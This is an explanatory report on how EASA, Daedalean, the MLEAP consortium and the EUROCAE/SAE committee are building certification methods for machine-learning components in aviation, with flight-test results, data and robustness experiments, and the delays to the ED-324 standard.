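# EASA's MLEAP project in context: CoDANN, Daedalean and the EUROCAE/SAE standard for machine learning in aviation

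## Why did aviation's software rules not fit neural networks, and what did EASA and Daedalean propose?

Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) was a research project that ran from 2022 to 2024 for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's common aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft designs. The researchers tested methods for showing that a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer, is safe enough to approve. The assurance process behind those methods came from two earlier projects that EASA ran with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up founded in 2016 to build autonomous flight software. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been drafting a similar industry standard, and EASA is writing its own rules.

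### How aviation approves software

Testing alone cannot show that flight software is safe, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the worst failures are too rare to turn up in any practical number of tests. Regulators therefore rely on development assurance, which means they gain confidence in a system by controlling and checking how its makers developed it.

How strictly software is checked depends on the harm its failure could do. Safety engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if a function stopped working or, often worse, gave a wrong answer without warning. The severity sets the development assurance level (DAL). Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety. A higher level adds objectives to meet and requires someone other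 than the author to check more of them. The level depends on how a function is used, whatever technology it runs on. Wrong landing guidance, for example, is a bigger hazard when it is fed to an autopilot than when it is shown to a pilot on a screen.

The central document for aviation software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept it as a means of compliance, a method for showing that a product meets a requirement. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. They record the links at every stage, so they can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

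Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, called structural coverage. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### What a learned program breaks

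The two EASA–Daedalean projects, known as CoDANN, dealt with supervised learning. An engineer wants a function *f* that is too complicated to write by hand, such as one that finds the position of a runway from a camera picture. The engineer collects examples that each pair an input *x* with the right answer *f(x)*, which usually comes from human annotators. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model until its outputs come close to the right answers on those examples. A neural network often has millions of parameters, and no one writes down what a runway looks like.

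A joint EUROCAE and SAE committee reviewed the existing standards against this way of working and published the result in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, better known by its subtitle, the Statement of Concerns. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, goes through the concerns one at a time.

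Ordinary software projects specify the intended behaviour in written "shall" statements, which a reviewer can check for omissions. Much of a learned component's intended behaviour comes from its training examples instead, so a gap in the examples has the same effect as a missing requirement that nobody has noticed.

Reviewers also cannot read a neural network's design as they can source code, because a table of weights has no logic that a person could follow. Nobody can therefore trace a learned parameter to the functional need it serves, so the two-way traceability that DO-178C requires stops at the edge of the network. Coverage measurement exposes unwanted code in ordinary software, but it is uninformative for a neural network. Every neuron plays some part in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

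EASA also classifies AI applications by how they divide work between people and machines, on a scale separate from the DAL. Level 1 applications assist people, Level 2 applications cooperate with people under their oversight, and Level 3 applications are advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The first guidance was cautious on both scales. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would initially accept no machine-learning parts at DAL A or B, and only models whose training ends before they fly.

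### The W-shaped process

The first project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks, ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It was an Innovation Partnership Contract, under which a company gets EASA's expertise early and the agency learns about a technology before it has to rule on it. The partners proposed learning assurance, which extends development assurance to components that learn their behaviour from data. They drew the process as a W. Aviation engineers draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down the left arm and verification going up the right. The W adds a second V for the data and the training.

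The running example was Daedalean's visual landing guidance system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) later described it in much more detail. A forward-facing camera takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. One neural network finds runways in them. A second takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe its geometry, such as the vanishing point of its sides. Ordinary software combines those numbers with the runway's width, from a database, to work out the aircraft's position and orientation, and a filter smooths the result.

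Work starts with system requirements, as in any avionics project. Here they define the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system has to handle: daylight, visibility above 4 km, the sun more than 5° above the horizon, and a marked, hard-surfaced runway between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles ahead. Engineers then assign some of the system requirements, including accuracy, to the learned component.

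*Data management* produces three sets of labelled images. Developers fit models on the training set and compare candidates on the validation set, but have no access to the test set. The team has to show that the data cover the whole domain (completeness) in the proportions expected in operation (representativeness). Daedalean flew approaches in Europe and Florida, annotated the runways, inspected the annotations and added synthetic images. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements alone, which also checks whether those requirements define the domain unambiguously.

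*Learning process management* produces a plan before training begins that specifies the error measures and their target values, the kinds of model to try, the training settings and the computers. Setting the targets first prevents a team from later picking whichever measure makes its model look best. *Model training* then produces one chosen model and a record detailed enough to reproduce it. The record must include evidence that no test picture leaked into the other two sets and that the targets did not change.

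In *learning process verification*, at the middle peak of the W, the team runs the chosen model on the test set for the first time. The team compares the errors with the earlier ones and looks for patterns, because a systematic error often means that data is missing. It passes failure cases on to the safety assessment. For the runway network, Daedalean's engineers also blurred patches of the image and measured how much the output changed, to see which parts of the image it depends on.

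*Model implementation* moves the model onto the aircraft's computer. *Inference model verification and integration* repeats the accuracy checks there, adds the usual checks on speed and memory, and traces the network's errors through the filter to the final guidance. In *independent data and learning verification*, the checkers return to the data. They confirm that the test set was used only for testing, that the data match the requirements and that any difference between the trained model and the installed one has been explained. The remaining steps verify the requirements of the component and then of the whole system. The system-level checks are ordinary aviation practice.

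The process specifies what must be checked more strictly than who must check it. The applicant does nearly all of this work, and most of the independent checking is done by other people in the same company. The regulator audits the records, which the FAA does at four "stages of involvement", from the plans to the finished product.

None of this restores the link between a requirement and a parameter. Engineers can trace an installed model back to its training run and its data, but for the rest they rely on a statistical argument. If the data are a fair sample of the domain, a generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, how far the error on new data can differ from the measured error (MLEAP later studied how to obtain such bounds in practice). The weak point is the assumption that the sample is fair. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves name a wrongly identified operating space as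 a major cause of real-world machine-learning failures, and careful training cannot correct that mistake.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

EASA (2021) later said the first project had shown that neural networks are feasible in safety-critical applications. That is generous, since EASA had said when it published the report that the study rested on "certain assumptions" and one use case. The study had also treated the model mostly as mathematics, separate from the machines that train and run it. The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered those machines and used a new example, a camera system that spots other aircraft. A neural network detects the aircraft in single images, and a conventional tracker follows them from one image to the next.

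Neural networks are usually trained on graphics processors with commercial software, but the computer on an aircraft is likely to be a different kind of chip running custom code. To make the model fit, engineers remove connections, store numbers with fewer digits and merge operations. Any of these changes can alter the outputs, so guarantees established for the trained model do not automatically apply to the installed one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) makes it a fundamental requirement that nothing be lost in this conversion. Engineers can show that a change preserves the required property, or they can test the installed model and base the guarantee on those measurements. If a change reduces accuracy too much, or its effects are hard to prove, they can make it during training instead.

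Some developers would prefer to fly with graphics processors. An appendix to the second project's report examined whether these could satisfy EASA's guidance on airborne electronics (AMC 20-152A) and on multi-core processors (AMC 20-193). The 2021 edition left out the appendix because it was confidential. Daedalean later made it public, and EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) records that it was added to the report in January 2024.

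The partners gave explainability a fairly modest role. They wanted it to help find out during development whether the team had specified the operating domain wrongly, and to give engineers, certifiers and pilots some account of individual outputs. For example, the landing system's display draws the estimated runway outline over the camera picture. Balduzzi and colleagues note that if the outline sits on the real runway, the computed position must be right however the network arrived at it, provided the database has the correct runway width.

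The statistical guarantee also stops holding when the camera's images differ from the training data, so the process requires an out-of-distribution detector, which flags such inputs. In the safety assessment, engineers then identify the hazards the network contributes to, assign DALs to it and the parts around it, and assess how much of its error the conventional software can compensate for. Filters can average out random errors but are much less effective against persistent ones, and successive images of a runway are so similar that an error in one will often recur in the next.

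### Flight tests in Florida

Between September 2020 and September 2021, Daedalean applied the W-shaped process to the landing system in a joint project with the FAA. One of the project's five goals was to verify that the process "can satisfy the intent" of the FAA's certification and development assurance processes.

The test flights took place on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182, with FAA staff invited aboard. The crew made eighteen approaches over two flights, plus a final landing on each flight. Seven approaches were to runways at Vero Beach that were not in the training data. The other eleven were at Sebastian, where the training data included 25 approaches to one runway and only two to the other. On the first approach, the system engaged 1.9 nautical miles out, and its guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track for most of the way down. The GPS position was uncertain by about 10 metres,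 and the team had no better reference.

During sharp turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds, because the prototype computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On two of the seven Vero Beach approaches, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked onto the right one. Its uncertainty estimate rose and it gave no guidance, which is better than giving wrong guidance. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. On another approach it slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was a little wrong. The outline check carried a proviso about this kind of error. As the light faded the system engaged later and later, and on the last landing, in conditions well outside its stated domain, it did not engage at all. The FAA pilots remarked that in evening conditions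 they could see the runway when the system did not detect it.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood the failure cases well. That seems fair for a prototype, but eighteen approaches in one day provide very little evidence about how often a system fails. The out-of-distribution detector, the main runtime safeguard on the statistical guarantee, was switched off because it was unfinished, so the flights could not show whether it works or whether it would have flagged the river.

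On the FAA's intent, the study's list of outcomes only describes the process in use, including evidence of generalisation, results on unseen data and mitigations for the shortcomings. It contains no FAA finding either way, and the FAA published the study with a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy. The agency's later position suggests that the question stayed open. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries about the draft EUROCAE/SAE standard, which has its own W-shaped process, because it focuses on how developers build a model and places too little emphasis on evaluating the finished one.

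### An applicant as co-author

Daedalean helped EASA work out what an applicant for a certificate would have to show, and it intended to apply for certificates itself. A disclaimer in the second report partly addresses this dual role. Under it, nothing in the report is binding advice, and nobody may read the report as creating expectations about any future approval.

That protects EASA from a claim that it promised something, but it does less to stop the choice of examples from shaping the guidance. A process developed on two camera systems with supervised learning will suit systems of that kind, and EASA's second concept paper, its guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications, still uses the landing system as a worked example. Daedalean also stood to gain from the process itself. In AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association, chief executive Bas Gouverneur calls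 the framework "universal", and the company expects other developers to come to it for guidance on certification.

EASA did invite outside comment. It took public comments on its first guidance until 30 June 2021 and allowed ten weeks for comments on the next version. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal for formal rules closed in March 2026. Other companies were involved too, and the same concept paper includes an automatic taxiing system from a contract with Boeing. A French and Canadian research group whose members include Airbus, Thales and Renault published findings in 2021 that Cima and colleagues call compatible, though that is the co-authors' own judgement.

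Consultation addresses the fear of a private deal better than it addresses the problem of framing, because people who comment on a draft mostly accept its structure. A stronger check would be for a company that had no part in writing the process to take a product all the way through it. Daedalean itself does not seem to have done this yet.

Its first candidate was PilotEye, a traffic detector for light aircraft developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval for modifying an existing aircraft design, with EASA validating in parallel. AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of the four audits by June 2025. Daedalean was seeking DAL C for both PilotEye and its helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, and expected certification by the end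 of that year. Gouverneur gave the same date at the 2025 Paris Airshow, in an interview for Scerri's *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025). When AOPA later wrote about PilotEye, the system had still passed only two audits, and no safety-critical AI had been certified anywhere in civil aviation.

The drone maker Destinus announced in August 2025 that it was buying Daedalean. Alcock (2025), in *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*, reported that Daedalean's technology could go into Destinus's uncrewed aircraft. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase for 180 million Swiss francs and that work for civil aviation would continue alongside defence. Neither company appears to have announced a certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista since.

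## What did MLEAP test, and what did it find?

The W-shaped process sets out what an applicant has to show, for example that the data are complete, but mostly not how to show it. EASA commissioned MLEAP to find usable means of compliance for learning assurance. The contract ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024, with €1,457,400 from the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, according to EASA's project flyer, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*.

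Three organisations shared the work. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, led the task on data. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, held the contract and led the task on generalisation, which is a model's ability to perform well on data it was not trained on. Numalis, a small company in Montpellier that sells software for verifying neural networks, led the task on stability and robustness. The teams surveyed published methods, tested some of them on simple public data sets, such as pictures of handwritten digits, and then applied the promising ones to three aviation cases.

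### The test cases

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the consortium's final report, describes the cases and their targets.

- Speech transcription turns radio exchanges between air traffic controllers and pilots into text. The target was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech. Airbus supplied about 150 hours of English spoken with French and Chinese accents, and the researchers added public recordings.
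- Damage inspection finds dents and lightning-strike marks in photographs of an aircraft's skin, with a target of 95% accuracy. The training set had 3,659 photographs for dents but only 28 for lightning strikes, although those 28 showed 440 strikes between them.
- ACAS Xu tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The standard version looks up its advice in tables with about 600 million entries. Neural networks could take up less storage, so the task was to reproduce the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous instructions. The target was 100%, and any difference from the tables counted as an error.

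ACAS Xu is unusual for machine learning because engineers can list every input in its operational design domain and already know the right answer for each, whereas they can't list every possible photograph of a dent.

### Checking the data

LNE's team reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. Most of them serve other purposes, such as finding wrong labels, so the researchers had to infer completeness and representativeness.

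The lightning-strike photographs show how difficult that was. There were so few that the project added altered copies of existing pictures, a technique called data augmentation. The researchers made 20 copies of each lightning-strike original and five of each dent original, then used several methods to check whether the copies had helped.

Principal component analysis can reduce each picture to a point on a flat plot, where evenly spread points suggest good coverage. The points for the original lightning-strike pictures were so scattered that the researchers could not tell whether the pictures covered a narrow range of cases badly or a vast range thinly. The copies filled in the plot, which suggested better completeness, but they also changed the pattern for dents, which suggested worse representativeness. Entropy, a measure of how much information a picture contains, indicated that the copies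 mostly spread the existing information around. Neuron coverage, which records how strongly the parts of a network respond to each picture, showed no difference in trend. In slides from the July 2024 closing event, published by EASA (2024), the researchers concluded from this that the model was not learning from the added pictures.

Anyone relying on the plot alone would have been too optimistic, because altered copies of 28 photographs can fill the gaps between its points without adding any new lightning strikes.

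Some methods did better when the data came with good descriptions. For the speech recordings, a search for rare combinations of attributes found that women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents were underrepresented. Developers can use this result to decide what to collect or test next. The photographs had few descriptions. They were not even labelled as indoor or outdoor, although weather and lighting were part of the stated domain.

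The researchers also tried a checklist from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, that compares a data set with the population a system will serve. In one set of recordings, women spoke about half of the controllers' samples, but roughly 20% of controllers worldwide are women, so the set failed the comparison. But a set with the true proportion would give a model fewer women's voices to learn from. EASA's full report describes this as a necessary trade-off, because developers must over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them properly.

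The same checklist produced an absurd result on ACAS Xu. The researchers had labelled any distance above 2,000 feet "safe", and about 95% of the samples fell into that class. They attributed this to their class boundaries, which they had chosen without air traffic experts, and warned readers not to treat the checklist results as ratings of the data sets.

Speech was the hardest kind of data to assess. The team wanted to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a recording. If recordings with similar meanings had similar embeddings, gaps between the embeddings would show what content was missing from the data. The team tested four kinds of speech embedding, and none captured meaning.

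Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in the *MLEAP* executive summary that no tested method isolated even a few of the 15 or more factors that affect completeness and representativeness. Every method needed expert interpretation, and none was enough alone, because measuring how well a sample matches the world requires knowing what the world contains and in what proportions. Developers collect data partly because they don't know this. The Airbus speech recordings, for instance, contained no emergency or abnormal communications. No calculation on the recordings alone could reveal that gap, so someone has to compare them with a description of the domain.

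The researchers therefore suggest that regulators first ask applicants to document how they assessed their data and why they chose those methods, and then have experts judge the answers. This approach is workable, but much weaker than requiring a measurement with a pass mark.

### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

A simple generalisation bound shows why it is hard to limit the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data.

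Suppose an engineer fixes one model before looking at any data and then measures its error, a number between 0 and 1, on *n* independent samples. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured error is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Training is different, because the algorithm looks at the data before it picks a model and may pick one that fits by luck. The limit therefore has to hold for every model the algorithm could have picked. If *k* bits are enough to describe a model, there are at most 2^k of them, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^k times larger. Setting that chance equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for the gap gives:

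gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from MLEAP. Take δ = 0.05, so that the bound holds with 95% probability. With a model of 8,000 bits and a million samples, the gap is at most about 0.05, which is informative. With a model of 8,000,000 bits, equivalent to 250,000 ordinary 32-bit parameters, and 100,000 samples, the bound is about 5.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless, and researchers call such bounds vacuous.

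More sophisticated bounds account for the data, the training algorithm or the trained model, and can be much tighter. Airbus Protect's team updated the survey of bounds from the first CoDANN project and chose more than a dozen to test. It calculated them before and after training, first on a public set of clothing pictures and then on the aviation cases. Before training, the bounds were vacuous for networks with many more parameters than samples. After training, they were tighter but still too loose for deep networks. EASA's full report says the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones.

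The slides add that the tight bounds came from small networks with a lot of data. ACAS Xu fits that description, but it needs a bound least, because a computer can compare its networks with every entry in the tables. Engineers most need a guarantee for the photograph and speech cases, which use deep networks.

The bounds were also little help in choosing a deep network's design. The researchers warn that some measures used in bounds, based on the size of a network's weights, increase when generalisation improves. At the closing event, EASA concluded that the methods tested had not provided satisfactory bounds and that others needed investigation. It also called generalisation a key enabler for AI in more critical systems, so the lack of satisfactory bounds matters most for the systems that are hardest to approve.

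### How the models performed

Ordinary testing revealed more. The damage detector scored 41% on lightning strikes and 61.91% on dents, far below the 95% target, and the researchers blamed the shortage of data. The 41% is a rough figure because the test set had only three photographs of lightning-strike damage.

The Airbus speech model did very well on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, and poorly on public recordings from elsewhere in Europe. The researchers suspected that the model had overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training data such as the microphones. A test set drawn only from the Airbus recordings would not have revealed the problem, nor would a generalization bound based on them, because such a bound applies only to new data from the same source.

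The ACAS Xu networks performed well but did not reach 100%. Most table entries are instructions not to turn, so the team tried adding examples of the rarer instructions and giving errors on them more weight. Neither clearly improved generalisation. Because the networks are imperfect, the planned controller switches back to the tables when it detects a situation where the networks and tables disagree.

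These results mean that MLEAP never took a model that met its target through the whole set of checks. The damage detector was still in development, so the results are not a fair measure of what Airbus could eventually certify.

An engineer can also rely on a separate test set instead of the training data. The test covers one finished model, so the calculation doesn't have to allow for 2^k alternatives and the size of the network doesn't matter. But testing for rare failures takes many trials. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − 0.00001)^n, which drops to 5% at about 300,000 trials. So an applicant who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Successive video frames are too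 similar to count as independent trials.

The team recommends supplementing bounds with error analysis, simulation and conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. It also asks developers to check where errors occur, because a model that is 95% accurate could still be wrong every time in one kind of weather.

### Testing and proving robustness

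EASA uses "stability" for small changes to normal inputs and "robustness" for adverse or unusual inputs. Numalis's team compared three families of methods. The ratings below come from EASA's full report and were made before the experiments.

| | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Measure performance on many sampled or altered inputs | Prove a property mathematically | Run field trials or have people judge the outputs |
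| Stability of the training algorithm | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| Robustness in rare cases | Suitable | In combination with statistical methods | For specific catastrophic scenarios |
| Whether the system can reach a dangerous state | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Main limit | Samples cover little of a large input space | Proofs usually cover small regions | Results depend on human judgement |

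Formal methods are the most attractive in theory, because a proof covers every input in a region, while a test covers only one. Some tools turn the network into constraints and search for an input that breaks the required property. Others, such as Numalis's Saimple, use abstract interpretation. Such a tool starts with a shape that contains all the inputs of interest, for example every version of a picture in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. It then calculates, layer by layer, a shape certain to contain all the resulting outputs. If that whole shape lies within one class, the tool has proved that the classification cannot change. If it doesn't, either the network is unstable there or the output shape is too loose an approximation, and the result doesn't show which.

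The researchers tried this on a network that detects craters in grey images from space with more than 95% accuracy. They allowed every pixel to change by one step in brightness and attempted a proof for each of 1,312 images. They proved 1,129 stable using shapes called zonotopes and 1,212 using polytopes, which fit more closely. When they allowed two steps, the numbers fell to 72 and 157. The slides raise the question of whether the failed proofs reflect a limitation of the method or a real weakness in the network. At least some reflect the method, since polytopes proved stability at one step for at least 83 images for which zonotopes had not. The experiment does not show how many of the other failures reflect a real weakness.

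Even a successful proof is local, meaning it holds only near one particular input. Covering the whole input space with such proofs is infeasible for images. If each proof covers one brightness step either way, a single pixel with 256 levels needs about 86 proofs. Two pixels need 86 × 86, or 7,396, and a 10 by 10 pixel image needs about 10^193. Wider proofs are possible for systems like ACAS Xu, which has a handful of inputs instead of thousands.

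To test robustness, engineers also have to specify the kind of disturbance. The team wrote mathematical models of solar flares and radiation for the crater images, and tested the damage detector with blur and changes in brightness. The detector's performance dropped sharply on dents visible in ordinary light. It dropped less on dents visible only under a lamp, but this means little because its accuracy on them was only about 0.1 in another of the team's experiments. For speech, the researchers found that changing the speed of recordings was not enough to assess robustness and that they would need more realistic disturbances and outside data.

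The other experiment tested the stability of the training algorithm. EASA's guidance asks applicants to analyse whether a small change in the training data produces a very different model. The team removed increasing amounts of the damage detector's training data and retrained the detector each time. Accuracy on dents visible in ordinary light held until 75% of the data was gone. Accuracy on dents visible only under a lamp suddenly rose after the team had removed 55%, then fell. Numalis called the requirement innovative but found little research on it and a high risk that applicants would struggle to meet it. EASA said it would clarify the objective.

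Formal analysis can also help find labelling errors. When the researchers investigated unusual stability results in a set of heartbeat recordings, they found a wrong annotation. They recommend checking the labels of any training example whose stability differs markedly from that of the others. This improves the data and doesn't require a proof about the whole network.

The task built on ForMuLA, a study of formal methods by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. EASA published the study in April 2023 and says it identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. MLEAP applied these methods to cases from several industries and compared them with the alternatives. EASA now regards formal methods as a confirmed way to check a model's stability, though the size of problem they can handle is limited.

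### The development pipeline

The consortium combined its recommendations into a six-step pipeline for applying the W-shaped process. It covers supervised models whose training ends before they enter service.

1. Assess the data. Developers estimate how much they need, check completeness and representativeness, and clean, balance and split the set.
2. Design the model to suit the data and the limits of the aircraft system, and choose the performance measures and pass marks.
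3. Train the model and evaluate its accuracy, generalisation and robustness, including measures that matter to the operator.
4. If the model misses its targets, find out why and go back to the data or the design.
5. Install the model and check it in its target environment. A large drop in performance sends the team back to the design.
6. If the system's requirements change after deployment, repeat the checks and, if necessary, retrain or replace the model.

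Most of this is sound engineering practice that an experienced team would recognise. The useful addition is the division between checks before training, which depend on a description of the operating domain, and checks after training, which use the model's behaviour to find faults in the data. The fourth step is risky because each time a team changes the model in response to test results, the test set becomes less independent, and the statistical guarantees assume independence. A strict applicant would need new test data after several rounds.

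EASA said at the closing event that the pipeline covers a large part of the necessary verification, but that someone still has to confirm whether it covers all the learning-assurance objectives. The experiment the consortium presented with the pipeline used the clothing pictures, not an aircraft system.

### The consortium's interests

An Airbus subsidiary ran the project, and Airbus supplied two of the three cases. Airbus will also apply for the approvals that this work is meant to make easier. Numalis sells a formal verification tool, so a favourable verdict on formal methods is good for its business. It used that tool in the experiments, led the task that compared formal methods with the alternatives, and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks.

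LNE is a public body under the French economy ministry and has evaluated more than 950 AI systems since 2008. Its involvement gives the project some independence, particularly on data. But LNE also offers AI certification, so it has a modest interest in there being AI systems to certify.

Many of the findings are unwelcome to the people who published them, which is the better reason to trust them. Airbus Protect reported that an Airbus detector reached less than half its target on lightning strikes, and that its own task found no adequate guarantee for deep networks. Numalis reported that the number of proofs fell from 1,129 to 72. The positive ratings of formal methods deserve more caution, since a vendor led that work and the authors assigned the ratings before running the experiments.

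Outsiders can repeat the experiments on public data but not those on Airbus's recordings and photographs, which remain confidential. EASA arranged to keep access to all the models, data and tools for two years from July 2024, so it could check the work itself.

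## What will the EUROCAE/SAE standard and EASA's rules require, and how do other efforts differ?

A joint committee of EUROCAE's Working Group 114 (WG-114) and SAE International's G-34 has been writing the industry standard since 2019. Its members come from companies, regulators and universities, and engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the European side. The committee published a Statement of Concerns and then, in 2024, a list of agreed terms. The standard is still a draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary flight software.

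### The machine learning constituent

The committee shares much of EASA's vocabulary, including learning assurance and a W-shaped process, but applies them to the machine learning constituent. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), committee members defined a constituent as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. The slides describe Draft 7, so details may change before publication.

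In Daedalean's landing system, for example, the network that estimates the runway's geometry and the step that crops its input image could form one constituent. The filter that smooths the results would remain ordinary software. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, or be a small part of one program.

Aviation already has standards for whole systems and for individual pieces of software and hardware. The constituent is a layer between the two, and the committee leaves the existing standards unchanged. This layer is needed because a software team can show that its code correctly implements the network it received without knowing whether the installed network is as accurate as the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can check this only after integrating the model into the surrounding system or software.

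Like DO-178C, the draft sets objectives, and the assurance level determines which of them apply and what records developers must produce. Developers cannot use the standard if the level is above DAL C.

### What the first issue leaves out

The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, and training must end before the model enters service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic management, but only up to DAL C or the equivalent ground levels. It does not cover human factors or information security.

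According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the cap at DAL C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add a more practical reason: the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The committee also presents the ban on learning in service as a way to limit risk. The ban follows from how developers gather evidence, because their test results apply only to the fixed model they tested.

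The committee does not explain the other two omissions, information security and human factors, but it started on both late. It approved a subgroup on information security only in July 2025, and its human factors subgroup still had to choose examples to study. A second issue of the standard is supposed to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

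These limits exclude a lot, probably including landing guidance that steers an autopilot, even though EASA and Daedalean developed the W-shaped process on a landing system. PilotEye, Daedalean's traffic detector, would just fit at DAL C. The standard's omission of human factors is also awkward given the cap, because many of the functions at DAL C and D advise a pilot, and their safety depends heavily on whether the pilot notices a mistake.

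### Is safety the same as performance?

The committee says it takes a performance-based approach because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

This makes some sense. Developers of ordinary software try to remove every error, but a useful neural network will always make some, so someone has to set limits on how many are acceptable and how large they can be. Safety engineers can work out these limits from the hazard assessment, and a network that stays within them meets its share of the safety requirements.

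But two systems can pass the same accuracy test without being equally safe. Suppose that two traffic detectors each miss an aircraft in 1% of images, and that the tracker behind them loses the aircraft after ten misses in a row. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses the aircraft in any given ten successive images is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. If the second detector's misses come in very long runs, for example whenever the sun is behind the other aircraft, the chance is close to 1 in 100.

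A safer system can also have a lower success rate. On two of its approaches in Florida, Daedalean's landing system gave no guidance because its uncertainty was too high. A simple success rate would count those approaches as failures, but a system that gave guidance despite that uncertainty would have scored better and been more dangerous.

The committee could reply that developers can set separate thresholds for runs of misses, for each kind of weather, and for wrong answers as opposed to missing ones. With enough thresholds, the statement becomes nearly true. But it is hard to know which thresholds to set, and developers can't learn from performance figures about a condition that nobody thought to test. The draft also has objectives for how developers manage their data and training, which would be unnecessary if good test results were enough to ensure safety.

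### The delays

SAE's first ballot on the draft closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

ED-324 missed the June date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed it as in development. In late October 2026 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, showed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Neither EUROCAE nor SAE appears to have announced the standard's publication or the result of the second ballot.

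The committee originally planned to publish the worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 30 June 2027. Even if the standard is published on time, its first users will have to apply it without the examples for about six months. The reports on human factors and information security have the same December target as the standard, but they assess concerns and do not yet provide guidance that developers could follow.

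The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it covers both aircraft and air traffic management, addresses the whole development of a constituent, and reflects practice across a wide range of companies and projects.

### EASA's proposed rules

A standard is voluntary. Industry experts write it, and it becomes important when regulators accept it as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. Applicants who follow it know that the regulator will accept their method, but they can propose a different one. A rule sets a requirement that applicants have to meet.

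EASA published its first proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. These will have little legal force until EASA connects them to the existing rules for each area of aviation, which a second proposal will do. EASA's announcement, reprinted as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published it or responded to the comments on the first.

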